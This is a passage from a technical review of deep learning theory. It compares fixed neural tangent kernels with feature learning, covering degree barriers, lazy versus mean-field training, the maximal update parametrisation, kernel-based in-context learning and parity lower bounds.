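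A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers. Ghorbani and colleagues give the formula for the number of independent functions of each degree on the sphere, and for d = 3,072 it yields:

| Degree | Independent functions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 |
| 2 | 4,720,127 |
| 3 | 4,836,554,752 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of this size. If photographs were isotropic, a fully connected network's NTK could learn the linear part of the target from that many images, but little more. Learning the quadratic part would take roughly a hundred times as many, and the cubic part roughly a hundred thousand times.

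These are orders of magnitude, since the theorem holds as d goes to infinity and does not give the exact location of each step. But the effect also appears in small simulations. Ghorbani and colleagues fitted the linear expansion of a two-layer network, with only the hidden weights free, to the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates. In 30 and in 50 dimensions, it did no better than predicting a constant. Those models also had a limited number of neurons, which creates a similar barrier. With unlimited data but between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) neurons, this kind of linearised network can fit polynomials only up to degree ℓ + 1.

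### Why photographs are easier

In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) found that kernel regression and a two-layer network reached similar accuracy on Fashion MNIST, a set of 60,000 small greyscale training images of clothing, and that only a linear fit fell behind. If the 784 pixels in each image were isotropic, a rotation-invariant kernel should barely beat the linear fit, because there are 307,719 independent quadratic functions of 784 isotropic inputs, about five times the number of training images.

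Their explanation is that images are far from isotropic. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so most of the variance lies in a few smooth, low-frequency patterns. The label also depends mainly on those patterns. To see how much this helps, they studied inputs with d₀ strong directions, in which the variance is r² times as large as in all the others, and a target that depends only on the strong directions. The barrier has the same form as before, but with d replaced by an effective dimension,

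d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

Suppose the input has 1,024 coordinates and 16 strong directions. If the variance is the same in every direction, the effective dimension is 1,024, and learning quadratic functions takes on the order of a million examples. If the strong directions have 8 times the variance of the others, the effective dimension falls to 128 and the kernel needs about 16,000 examples. At 64 times the variance, the effective dimension is 16 and a few hundred examples are about enough. The kernel then does as well as it would if the input contained only the 16 strong directions.

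In simulations with these dimensions, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the effective dimension predicted how much data the NTK needed. Ordinary trained networks had lower error, and their error depended less on the variance ratio. Their error still rose when the ratio was small, which the theory did not explain.

The help disappears if the label depends on directions in which the inputs vary little. The same paper tested this on images. One experiment added noise to the high-frequency patterns of Fashion MNIST, in both training and test images, which makes the inputs more isotropic but leaves the informative low-frequency patterns unchanged. The accuracy of the kernel methods fell quickly, while the network's fell much less. Another experiment replaced the low-frequency patterns with random noise of the same mean and covariance, so that only the weaker patterns still carried information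 about the label. Kernel accuracy again fell much faster than network accuracy, both for fully connected networks on Fashion MNIST and for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Kernels therefore score well on ordinary photographs largely because the directions that vary most happen to be the ones that matter for the label.

### Predicting the learning curve

Two strengths of direction are a crude model of an image. Karkada and colleagues give a formula for any covariance. They take the principal components of the inputs, with variances γ₁, γ₂ and so on, and propose that the eigenfunctions of a rotation-invariant kernel are close to Hermite polynomials in those components. These are the polynomials that are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution, starting with 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. The eigenvalue of each one is approximately

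c_ℓ × γ₁^α₁ × γ₂^α₂ × …,

where αᵢ is the degree in component i, ℓ is the total degree and c_ℓ is a number that depends on the kernel.

For instance, let c₁ = 0.1 and c₂ = 0.01, and compare a direction of variance 1 with a direction of variance 0.01. The quadratic function of the strong direction has eigenvalue 0.01, and the linear function of the weak direction has eigenvalue 0.001, so the kernel learns the quadratic function first. Degree alone determines the order of learning only when the inputs are isotropic.

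Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian inputs in two limiting cases, then tested it on images from CIFAR-5m (millions of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (a large, varied collection of photographs). They predicted the test error of kernel regression at each training set size from the covariance of the images and a polynomial decomposition of the target, without building the kernel matrix. The predictions worked for artificial polynomial targets and for real two-class labels.

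The formula requires c_ℓ to fall quickly with the degree and inputs to be roughly Gaussian along each component. For the ReLU NTK, it also requires a high effective dimension. Its predictions get worse on simpler data such as handwritten digits and tables of measurements. It also can't forecast performance on a new task from unlabelled images alone, since finding the polynomial decomposition of the target requires labels.

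They also trained three-layer ReLU networks on polynomial targets in the feature-learning regime, where the hidden layers change substantially. These networks learned the polynomials in the same order as the kernel, but the training time grew only like 1/√λ, compared with 1/λ under a fixed kernel. A target with an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller therefore took about 100 times as long to learn, instead of 10,000 times. So learning simple functions before complicated ones is not evidence that a network's kernel is fixed.

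### What convolution and depth add to a kernel

Fixed kernels can differ greatly between architectures. The NTK of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way is a kind of rotation, so this kernel gives exactly the same scores on shuffled images as on the originals. It does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in the image, and its kernel compares images patch by patch. That kernel is not rotation-invariant, so the degree barrier as stated does not apply to it.

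The simplest convolutional kernel compares patches of 3 by 3 pixels and averages over all positions. This could reduce the data needed, because there are far fewer terms to learn. A colour patch has 27 numbers, which give 378 quadratic terms and 3,654 cubic ones, while the whole image gives millions of quadratic terms and billions of cubic ones. However, this kernel cannot represent products of distant pixels. Deeper convolutional kernels recover some of these products by combining patches. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the kernel of their small convolutional network performed about as well as the network itself.

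Depth alone has much less effect on what the kernel can learn. In *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, Bietti and Bach (2020) proved that the NTK eigenvalues of fully connected ReLU networks, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere of fixed dimension d, fall like k^(−d) with the polynomial degree k, whatever the number of layers. Two kernels whose eigenvalues agree up to constant factors assign finite norms to the same functions, so the kernels of a two-layer network and a hundred-layer network can represent the same set of functions, apart from a restriction to even or odd functions that can arise without bias terms.

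On the sphere, the ReLU kernel depends only on u, the cosine of the angle between two inputs. Near u = 1 it contains a term proportional to √(1 − u), which determines how fast the eigenvalues fall at high degree. Adding another ReLU layer increases the term's coefficient but doesn't change the square root, so the eigenvalues still fall at the same rate.

The Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x'‖), is older and much simpler, but it has the same kink because the distance ‖x − x'‖ on the sphere is √(2(1 − u)). *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) proved that the Laplace kernel gives finite norms to exactly the same functions as the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network with biases, and that the NTKs of deeper networks do so for at least these functions. Chen and Xu (2020) then proved, in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, that the deeper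 networks' NTKs give finite norms to no others.

Constant factors can still matter in practice. Chen and Xu's formulas imply that, if we include biases of the standard size and scale each kernel so that K(x, x) = 1, the coefficients of high powers of u grow in proportion to the number of hidden layers, so a network with nine hidden layers gives these powers nine times the weight that a network with one does. Two kernels with the same function space can therefore have different test errors on the same 50,000 images. But adding depth does not remove the degree barrier for isotropic inputs, because the kernel remains rotation-invariant.

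These results count against claim 3, that a fixed kernel can efficiently learn whatever a network can. The natural candidate for a deep fully connected network is its own NTK, which is nearly interchangeable with a two-layer network's kernel and with a Laplace kernel, which isn't derived from a network at all. Chen and Xu report experiments in which a close relative of the Laplace kernel slightly outperformed the NTK. If depth helps fully connected networks learn, most of that help must come from something the fixed kernel leaves out. Bietti and Bach similarly conclude that the kernel regime is of limited use for understanding depth. They also note, in the kernel's favour, that for many of the functions that deep networks represent much more compactly than shallow ones, nobody knows an efficient way to learn the deep network.

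None of this refutes claim 3, because someone who knows which directions matter can choose a fixed kernel that stretches the inputs along them. The difficulty arises when the target depends on a few directions and nobody knows beforehand which ones. In that case, networks trained by gradient descent can sometimes beat the barrier.

### In-context learning with a fixed kernel

Turnbull and Simon's main result is that fixed kernels can do in-context learning, which many researchers associate with learned features. A language model learns in context when it infers a task from a few examples in its prompt and applies it to a new input, without changing its weights. Turnbull and Simon studied a simple version that Raventós and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which every task is a linear function.

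A task is a vector β with d coordinates. A training example, called a context, consists of L pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is β·xᵢ plus a little noise, followed by one more input x without its answer. The learner receives the context as a single list of numbers (47 when d = 5 and L = 7) and has to predict β·x. During training, every β comes from a fixed pool of T tasks drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The test is whether the learner can also predict β·x when β is not in the pool.

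The best strategy on the training distribution is to assume that β is always one of the T known tasks and to average them, weighted by how well each fits the pairs. Turnbull and Simon call this the memorising solution. It does badly on new tasks, where the best strategy is the generalising solution, which is ordinary ridge regression on the pairs in the context. Nothing in the training objective rewards the generalising solution, yet transformers (the architecture behind language models) often learn it. Some then lose it with further training. Most explanations of why they lose it involve two competing circuits inside the network.

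Turnbull and Simon's explanation uses only the order of the eigenfunctions. They split the memorising solution into polynomials in the entries of the context. Kernel regression learns these in order of degree:

- **Degree one.** The predictor applies the average of the training tasks to x and ignores the pairs.
- **Degree three.** The predictor adds a multiple of (Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ)·x, corrected for the average task. Each term is a product of three entries of the context.
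- **Higher odd degrees.** The predictor picks up finer details of the pool, which pull its answer towards the nearest training task.

Only the degree-three term generalises. Since yᵢ is roughly β·xᵢ, the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is roughly (L/d)β when the inputs have variance 1/d in each direction. The kernel therefore recovers the task from the pairs, up to scale, for any β. Full ridge regression would also correct for the actual spread of the inputs in each context, which requires inverting a matrix. A cubic polynomial can use only the expected spread, so it captures a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the right answer. This fraction is 64% for d = 8 and L = 16, and 96% for d = 3 and L = 96.

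Learning this term takes about L²d²/2 contexts, because roughly that many quadratic eigenfunctions have larger eigenvalues and are learned first. For d = 8 and L = 16, this is about 8,200 contexts, far fewer than the degree barrier would suggest for a cubic function of so many inputs. The number is smaller because the contexts are not isotropic. All the pairs in one context share the same β, which gives the useful cubic term an unusually large eigenvalue.

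The higher terms depend on statistics of the task pool beyond its mean and covariance, such as skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are). For a Gaussian distribution, the mean and covariance determine all the other statistics. In a finite pool drawn from a Gaussian, those other statistics deviate by chance from their Gaussian values, and the kernel memorises the deviations. On this account, the generalising solution is an underfitted version of the memorising one.

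Turnbull and Simon could use at most about 50,000 contexts with exact kernel regression. The measured errors in that range agreed with the theory, but memorisation would have required far more data. To reach memorisation, they used random-feature networks, whose hidden layer is random and frozen. With d = 4, L = 5 and eight training tasks, the error on new tasks fell between about 10⁵ and 10⁶ contexts, as the network learned the cubic term. The error began to rise again after about 10⁷ contexts, when the network began to learn the next term.

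Another run used only four training tasks in three dimensions, adjusted to have mean zero and equal variance in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The frozen network started to generalise after about a million contexts, became nearly perfect on new tasks and had still not memorised the four training tasks after about a billion. This shows that generalising does not require many tasks, but it was a single run with a long context of 96 pairs, and four tasks drawn at random would usually have unequal variances and give worse results.

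Raventós and colleagues found that transformers generalise when their training pool contains enough different tasks. Turnbull and Simon reproduced the pattern with frozen random features, and argue that a larger pool helps mostly because its statistics are closer to Gaussian. To test this in models whose features can change, they trained 12-layer transformers on three kinds of pool, each with 256 tasks and the same mean and covariance. One was an ordinary random draw. The other two were symmetric, which removes skewness, and had either 30% of their original kurtosis or almost none. All the models first approached the generalising solution. Those trained on the ordinary pool began to memorise earliest, those with reduced kurtosis began later, and those with almost no kurtosis didn't memorise during the 300,000 training steps. The two symmetric pools give the cleaner test of kurtosis, because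 the ordinary pool also differed in skewness.

The transformer result supports the theory's account of what models memorise and in what order. It does not show that transformers use a fixed kernel, since networks that learn features can follow the same order. To save data, Turnbull and Simon ran most of the experiments with a special kernel that is linear in the final input x and leaves out polynomials that the solution doesn't need, so part of the solution was built into the kernel. They checked the predicted eigenfunctions against Gaussian, Laplace and ReLU tangent kernels. They expect standard kernels like these to behave in the same way given enough data, but they call this an informed guess.

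They also limit their claims to linear tasks with Gaussian inputs and leave nonlinear tasks and natural language to future work. They say that feature learning certainly makes in-context learning more efficient. Inefficiency is the weak point of the result as support for claim 3, since the frozen networks needed up to a million contexts to learn linear regression in three or four dimensions.

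## Is the fixed kernel the only infinite-width limit?

Width alone does not turn a network into a kernel method. The limit theorem also relies on the factor 1/√N in front of the sum over neurons. With a different factor and a matching learning rate, an infinitely wide network can learn features. Very wide networks therefore don't necessarily face the data barriers that fixed kernels face.

### Large outputs make a model lazy

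In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), Chizat, Oyallon and Bach separated the effect of scale from the effect of width. They considered training f = αh, where α is a large constant and h is any differentiable model, neural network or not, whose output starts at zero. To raise f by 1, training has to raise h by only 1/α, so the weights move by only about 1/α. Over that distance the gradient of h hardly changes, so the model behaves like its linear expansion at the starting weights. Chizat and colleagues called this lazy training and proved that, over any fixed training time, the gap between the model and its linear version shrinks at least as fast as 1/α as α grows.

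The argument requires the output to start near zero, because α would otherwise also magnify the random initial output and training would have to undo it. We can ensure this by subtracting the initial output, or by pairing each neuron with another that has the same hidden weights and the opposite output weight. The learning rate also has to shrink in proportion to 1/α². *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) explains that with both changes, early training proceeds at the same speed for every α.

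A network with no nonlinearity shows how little width has to do with it. Let f = (α/N)Σⱼaⱼwⱼ, with one training input equal to 1, and set the learning rate in proportion to N/α². The kernel that drives training is then λ = (1/N)Σⱼ(aⱼ² + wⱼ²). If λ starts at 2 and the output starts at 0, training in very small steps gives

λ = 2√(1 + f²/α²).

How much the kernel changes does not depend on the width N. When the network fits a label of 1 with α = 1, its kernel rises from 2 to 2.83. With α = 100, it rises only to 2.0001. Two neurons are enough to produce these values, for example one with a = 1 and w = 1 and another with a = 1 and w = −1. So a network can be lazy with as few as two neurons, and a large width does not guarantee laziness.

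Large starting weights have the same effect as a large α. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, doubling all the starting weights multiplies the output by eight, which is equivalent to multiplying α by eight.

The usual scaling factor 1/√N equals √N times 1/N, so the network in the limit theorem is an average over neurons multiplied by α = √N. Widening the network raises α, which makes training lazy. For two-layer networks in general, Chizat and colleagues showed that training becomes lazy whenever N times the factor in front of the sum grows without bound. With a factor of 1/N, the borderline case, this product stays at 1.

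### What laziness cost in experiments

Chizat and colleagues tested how lazy training affects test error. They generated labels with a teacher network of three ReLU neurons and trained a student network of 50 neurons on 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions. The student's test error grew with the size of its starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model. They also recorded the lowest test error at any point in training, to check that the higher error was not due to a lack of regularisation. In another experiment, they increased the number of student neurons, N. Wide students predicted poorly when their output was scaled by 1/√N, but their test error stayed close to zero when it was scaled by 1/N.

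The reason is visible when the inputs are two-dimensional. Simon and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional version with 200 student neurons. At α = 0.1, the neurons grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. At α = 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell.

For image networks, Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with values of α from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy dropped substantially as α grew and then reached a plateau. They also widened VGG-11 and a residual network (ResNet) seven or eight times and compared ordinary training with lazy training at α = 10 million:

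| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Hand-designed fixed features | not reported | 82.3% |
| Random fixed features | not reported | 84.2% |

The gap of about 30 percentage points exaggerates the weakness of fixed kernels. The lazy networks did not come close to fitting their training images, despite having far more parameters than images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some of the kernel's eigenvalues are extremely small. The last two rows of the table, taken from earlier papers, show that linear methods with better fixed features can be much more accurate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the accuracy of VGG-11 and ResNet does not come from their linear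 expansions, which counts against claim 2. It is much weaker evidence against claim 3, which allows any fixed kernel.

The wide residual network of Lee and colleagues did stay close to its linear version on the same images, but they had chosen a setup in which it was expected to. Chizat and colleagues accept that wide networks can be lazy, but claim that the networks that perform well are far from the lazy limit.

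### A limit in which neurons move

Now set α to 1, so that the output is a plain average over neurons:

f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x).

The earlier estimates no longer imply a fixed kernel. The gradient with respect to wⱼ now has size 1/N instead of 1/√N. The tangent kernel adds up N products of two such gradients, so it has size 1/N, and at an ordinary learning rate the output would hardly change. Raising the learning rate in proportion to N makes the output change at a normal speed again. Each neuron then moves by about N × 1/N, which doesn't shrink with width.

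For N = 10,000, the approximate sizes are:

| Quantity | Factor 1/√N | Factor 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 1 | 10,000 |
| Movement of each neuron's weights | 0.01 | 1 |
| Change in each neuron's contribution to the output | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Relative change in the kernel | 0.0001 | 1 |

Each neuron contributes the same amount to the change in the output under both scalings, but with the factor 1/N it has to move a hundred times as far to do so. With the factor 1/√N, cancellation between neurons keeps the change in the kernel to about 1/N, the square of each neuron's movement. With the factor 1/N, each neuron's movement is of order one, so the kernel also changes by an amount of order one and can't stay fixed.

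Three groups studied this limit in 2018: Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks*; Chizat and Bach, in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*; and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*. It is called the mean-field limit, a term from physics for systems in which each particle responds only to the average of all the others. A neuron's gradient depends on the other neurons only through the network's output, which is their average. With infinitely many neurons, one can therefore track the distribution of (a, w) across neurons instead of each neuron separately. A partial differential equation describes how this distribution changes during training.

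The linear network shows what the movement achieves. Suppose the inputs have many coordinates and are isotropic, and the target is the first coordinate, x₁. Before training, the infinitely wide network's kernel K(x, x) is 2 for an input of length 1 in any direction. Once the network has fitted the target, the kernel is 2.83 along the first coordinate and 2.41 along every other. If the target is 10x₁, the values are about 20 and 11. Training has increased the kernel most along the direction the target depends on, without anyone having to know that direction beforehand.

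The mean-field limit is harder to analyse than the kernel limit because there is no closed formula for the trained network. However, Chizat and Bach proved that when a two-layer network has infinitely many neurons and sufficiently varied starting weights, its training reaches the best possible loss if it converges. Lazy training of a finite network has no such guarantee when there are too few neurons to fit all the data. In an experiment by Chizat and colleagues with 50 neurons and a constant supply of fresh examples, networks with large starting weights got stuck at a poor solution, while those with small starting weights did well.

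### Every scaling is one or the other

Deep networks have many more possible scalings, because each layer can have its own. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified a large family of them. In this family, each layer's trainable weights are multiplied by N^(−a) and start with standard deviation N^(−b), where a and b may differ between layers, and the learning rate is proportional to N^(−c). The limit theorem, the mean-field limit and the default settings of common software each correspond to a choice of these exponents.

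Some choices are useless. In an unstable scaling, the activations (the outputs of the hidden neurons) or the network's output grow without bound as the network gets wider. In a trivial one, the output doesn't change at all in any fixed number of steps. Yang and Hu proved that every remaining choice has exactly one of two properties:

- **Feature learning.** For some training data and some input, the activations in the last hidden layer change by an amount per neuron that does not vanish as N grows.
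- **Kernel regime.** There is one fixed kernel K such that every training step changes the output at x by −ηK(x, xₜ) times the slope of the loss at the current example xₜ.

A single number r, calculated from the exponents, determines which property holds. Each activation in the last hidden layer changes by about N^(−r). The network learns features if r is zero and is in the kernel regime if r is positive. The scaling in the limit theorem has r = ½, and the mean-field scaling has r = 0.

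There is no limit between the fixed kernel and limits in which activations change by an amount of order one, such as a limit whose kernel drifts slightly during training. When activations change by a vanishing amount, each nonlinearity acts on the change approximately linearly, and effects that require two layers to change together are smaller still. Only first-order terms remain in the limit, and a fixed kernel describes those completely. Under any fixed kernel, doubling the learning rate doubles the first change in the output. This fails when activations change by an amount of order one, because the curvature of the nonlinearity then matters.

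The theorem covers only fully connected networks whose nonlinearity is tanh (a smooth S-shaped function) or a close, smooth approximation of ReLU, trained by stochastic gradient descent for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. The limit on steps excludes the catapult, whose timing depends on log N. The nonlinearity is also essential. A linear network with one hidden layer and a frozen output layer can have both properties at once, since its hidden activations can change a great deal while its kernel stays fixed. The kernel is fixed because the output is a linear function of the trainable weights.

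In the kernel regime, training an infinitely wide network does not change the similarity scores given by its last hidden layer. Pretraining on one task and then fitting a new output layer for another would therefore work no better than starting from random weights. Yang and Hu proved that this remains true even if the second stage trains the whole network. Modern language models rely on pretraining, so they cannot be close to this limit throughout their training. Yang and Hu also computed feature-learning limits for word embeddings and few-shot image classification, and these performed better than the corresponding kernel limits.

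Adaptive optimisers such as Adam adjust each weight's step size using its past gradients. For these optimisers, *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) proves that a stable, nontrivial infinite-width limit either learns features or falls into an "operator regime", a nonlinear version of the kernel regime. Pretraining is useless in the operator regime, as it is in the kernel regime. So an infinitely wide network that learns no features under Adam need not train by the linear rule of a fixed kernel.

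### The maximal update parametrisation

Feature learning requires r to be exactly zero, and any positive value gives a kernel, so someone who chose the exponents without considering features would probably get a kernel. The standard parametrisation, the default in the software library PyTorch, is one such choice. It leaves out the factor 1/√N and draws smaller starting weights instead.

One gradient step on a middle layer with learning rate η changes each activation in the last hidden layer by about η√N. These changes line up with the output weights, so their effects add up instead of cancelling, and the output changes by about ηN. With N = 10,000, a learning rate of 0.01 would change each activation by about 1 but the output by about 100. To keep the change in the output to about 1, the learning rate has to fall to about 0.0001, and each activation then changes by only about 0.01, so the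 features barely move.

Yang and Hu solve this by dividing the output by √N, so that a learning rate of order one changes both the activations and the output by about 1. The first layer's number of inputs does not grow with N, so its activations would still change by only about 1/N. Yang and Hu therefore multiply that layer's effective learning rate by N so that it learns too. The resulting scaling is called the maximal update parametrisation, or µP. They proved that it is the only stable scaling in their family in which every layer's weights contribute as much as they can to the change in the network. With one hidden layer, µP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

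They also checked the predicted learning rates on ReLU networks with two hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Under the standard parametrisation, the largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/N, and under µP it stayed constant.

This helps developers choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which they must set before training and cannot afford to test at many values on a very large model. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) extends µP to Adam and shows that hyperparameters tuned on a small model remain nearly optimal for a much wider one. The tests covered machine translation, language-model pretraining and image classification. Simon and colleagues reproduce a comparison of transformers of different widths, in which the best learning rate falls as width grows under the standard parametrisation but stays nearly constant under µP.

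### Which side is practical training on?

A parametrisation is a rule for how starting weights and learning rates change with width, so a single network has no particular parametrisation. A network with 4,096 neurons per layer, for example, fits both the standard parametrisation and µP, with different constants. A standard network of ordinary size can therefore learn features, and Yang and Hu stress that their result about the standard parametrisation concerns only the infinite-width limit. In practice, the result implies that if developers kept widening such a network and lowered the learning rate as required, training would change its features less and less.

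In their 2026 review, Simon and colleagues describe it as widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features, and they recommend µP because most tasks need feature learning. They make an exception for fine-tuning language models (training them further on a narrower task), where recent evidence points to nearly linear behaviour.

The success of µP supports this view only indirectly. It shows that the feature-learning limit is a good guide to how the best settings change with width, which would be surprising if real networks were close to the kernel limit. But it does not show how much of a model's accuracy comes from learned features. Simon and colleagues also say that the theory does not fully explain why the transfer works so well. The theory describes what happens as width goes to infinity, whereas the widths of real models are much smaller than the sizes of their datasets.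 The transfer is useful only if the best settings stop changing at moderate widths. Researchers have found evidence for this in a few network statistics, but so far have no complete explanation. Determining which limit a particular network is closer to requires measuring how much its kernel and hidden layers change during training.

### Do lazy networks learn features after all?

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute that lazy networks learn no features. They accept that each neuron changes by a vanishing amount, but argue that the layer should be considered as a whole. If each of N activations changes by 1/√N, the vector of changes has length √N × 1/√N = 1, which does not vanish as N grows. They also prove that the inner product of the last hidden layer's activations at two inputs changes during training with probability 1, even as the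 width goes to infinity.

Both points are compatible with Yang and Hu's result, because the two groups measure different things. Yang and Hu divide the inner product by N. With 10,000 neurons, the undivided inner product is typically in the thousands, and lazy training changes it by about 1. The predictions of a new output layer fitted to these activations depend on the relative sizes of the inner products, which lazy training hardly changes.

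The equation that St-Arnaud and colleagues start from also shows what kind of feature the last hidden layer learns in a lazy network with one output. The input to every neuron in that layer changes by the same function of x, multiplied by the neuron's output weight and by 1/√N. That function is a weighted sum of fixed-kernel values at the training points. The layer therefore does learn something from the labels, spread thinly over all its neurons, but a fixed-kernel method could have learned it too.

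Their experiment is harder to interpret. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text and measured how far the last hidden layer moved:

| Measurement | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the whole layer | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest change in one neuron | 0.096 | 0.138 |
| Typical change per neuron (first row divided by √N) | 0.049 | 0.061 |

In the lazy regime, the change in the whole layer should stay about the same as the width grows, and the typical change per neuron should fall from 0.049 to about 0.028, but both rose. Two widths are too few to establish a trend, but these networks did not behave as lazy networks should, so they are not evidence of what lazy networks learn. St-Arnaud and colleagues also say that they keep the last hidden layer finite while the other layers become infinitely wide. Individual neurons can still move noticeably in that setting,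 but it is not the limit that Yang and Hu classified.

St-Arnaud and colleagues also argue that Yang and Hu's theory relies on networks without nonlinearities. This is true of the word-embedding calculation, but the classification theorem assumes a nonlinearity and fails without one. Their objection about the word embeddings is stronger. With one hidden layer, the initial representations of different words are independent, but a second hidden layer with ReLU makes them correlated. However, the network receives each word as a vector with a single 1 in that word's own position, so all pairs of words are equally far apart. In the infinite-width limit, the initial correlation is therefore the same for every pair and carries no information about which words are alike.

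Part of the disagreement is about what counts as feature learning. Yang and Hu require the activations to change by an amount per neuron that does not vanish as width goes to infinity. Another possible definition requires the similarity scores between inputs to change. The two conditions could differ in principle, because a layer could rotate all its activation vectors together without altering any score, but Yang and Hu proved that they coincide for the scalings they classify. St-Arnaud and colleagues count any change in the layer as a whole, which is a much weaker requirement.

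Whether a network reduces to a fixed kernel does not depend on how feature learning is defined. The linear network with a frozen output layer can learn features by Yang and Hu's definition and still have a fixed kernel. St-Arnaud and colleagues' definition counts infinitely wide lazy networks as learning features too, but their formula for the trained network's predictions is still kernel regression with the NTK, plus what remains of the random initial output.

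## Are there problems that networks learn and fixed kernels cannot?

Even if a network changes its features, a well-chosen fixed kernel might be able to learn everything the network can. Refuting claim 3 therefore requires ruling out every fixed kernel, including those nobody has tried. A short counting argument does this for some families of problems.

### The counting argument

Kernel regression predicts with Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), where the labels affect only the coefficients αᵢ. With n training inputs, every predictor it can return is therefore a linear combination of the same n functions, K(x, x₁) to K(x, xₙ). These functions span a space V that has at most n dimensions and does not depend on the labels.

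Let ⟨f, g⟩ be the average of the product of f and g over the inputs. Suppose the target could be any of M functions, f₁ to f_M, where ⟨fᵢ, fᵢ⟩ = 1 for each function and any two different functions are orthogonal, meaning that ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ = 0.

1. Pick orthogonal functions e₁, e₂ and so on that span V, each with an average square of 1. There are at most n of them. The best approximation to fⱼ within V captures a share Σᵢ⟨fⱼ, eᵢ⟩² of it.
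2. Now fix one eᵢ and look at all M targets. The numbers ⟨fⱼ, eᵢ⟩ are the coordinates of eᵢ along M perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras, their squares add up to at most the average square of eᵢ, which is 1.
3. Adding this up over all the eᵢ, the shares captured of all M targets total at most n. The average share is at most n/M.

The proof uses no property of the kernel, the loss function or the ridge penalty, so the bound holds even for a kernel designed with full knowledge of the input distribution. A linear model with p features obeys the same bound with p in place of n, because its predictors span at most p dimensions.

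Parities are the standard example. The input is d bits, each equal to 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. If the bits are independent and uniform, any two different parities are orthogonal, because their product is the parity of the bits that appear in only one of them, which averages to zero. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 bits out of 100, so a kernel method given a million examples can capture at most about 1.3% of the target on average, and needs at least 37 million to capture half of it.

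Far fewer examples are enough to identify the correct parity. Each noise-free example rules out about half of the remaining wrong parities, so after 40 examples the chance that any wrong one still fits is below 1 in 10,000. Checking all 75 million candidates to find the right one is slow but possible. The kernel method fails because it can only combine functions that were fixed without using the labels.

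The bound holds on average over targets. A kernel whose features include a few particular parities can learn those from very little data, but no kernel can do this for most parities.

### Why plain parities are not enough

The same count also causes trouble for gradient descent. If a network's output starts at zero, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of the label times g(x), where g(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. Step 2 of the proof also applies to g, so the squared correlation between g and the label, averaged over the M possible targets, is at most 1/M of g's average square. For 5 bits out of 100, a typical correlation is about 1/8,700. An average over m random examples has an error of about 1/√m, which is larger than the correlation unless m is around 75 million. With fewer examples, the first gradient is nearly the same whichever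 five bits determine the label.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, recall a more general form of this result for statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. If the number of relevant bits grows with d, no such algorithm can learn parities with a polynomial number of sufficiently noisy queries. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) states that for a fixed number of bits k, these algorithms need at least about d^k queries, which translates to about d^(k−1) examples. It adds that the matter is subtler when training reuses the same examples.

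A network might therefore need fewer examples than a kernel to learn a plain parity, by a factor of d. This separation is real for the parity of two bits, known as XOR, where networks need about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, and kernels need about d².

*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) reports a larger gap in an experiment with 4 relevant bits out of 30. With 10,000 examples, a network trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent reached an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, while regression with the NTK did no better than a trivial predictor at any sample size tested. The problem is small, with only 27,405 possible parities. The paper also states more generally that networks learn k-bit parities from 2^O(k) times a fixed power of d examples, which conflicts with the statistical-query bounds. For this statement it cites a theorem by Glasgow, which *RL for Reasoning*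 cites only for two bits.

The separation can be much larger only if the data contain a simpler pattern that early gradient steps can detect and that leads the network to learn the rest.

### How one gradient step finds a direction

The simplest signal a network can start learning from is a linear correlation. Suppose the inputs have d independent Gaussian coordinates and the label is y = g(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector. Suppose also that the labels average zero and that g has a linear part, so y is correlated with u·x.

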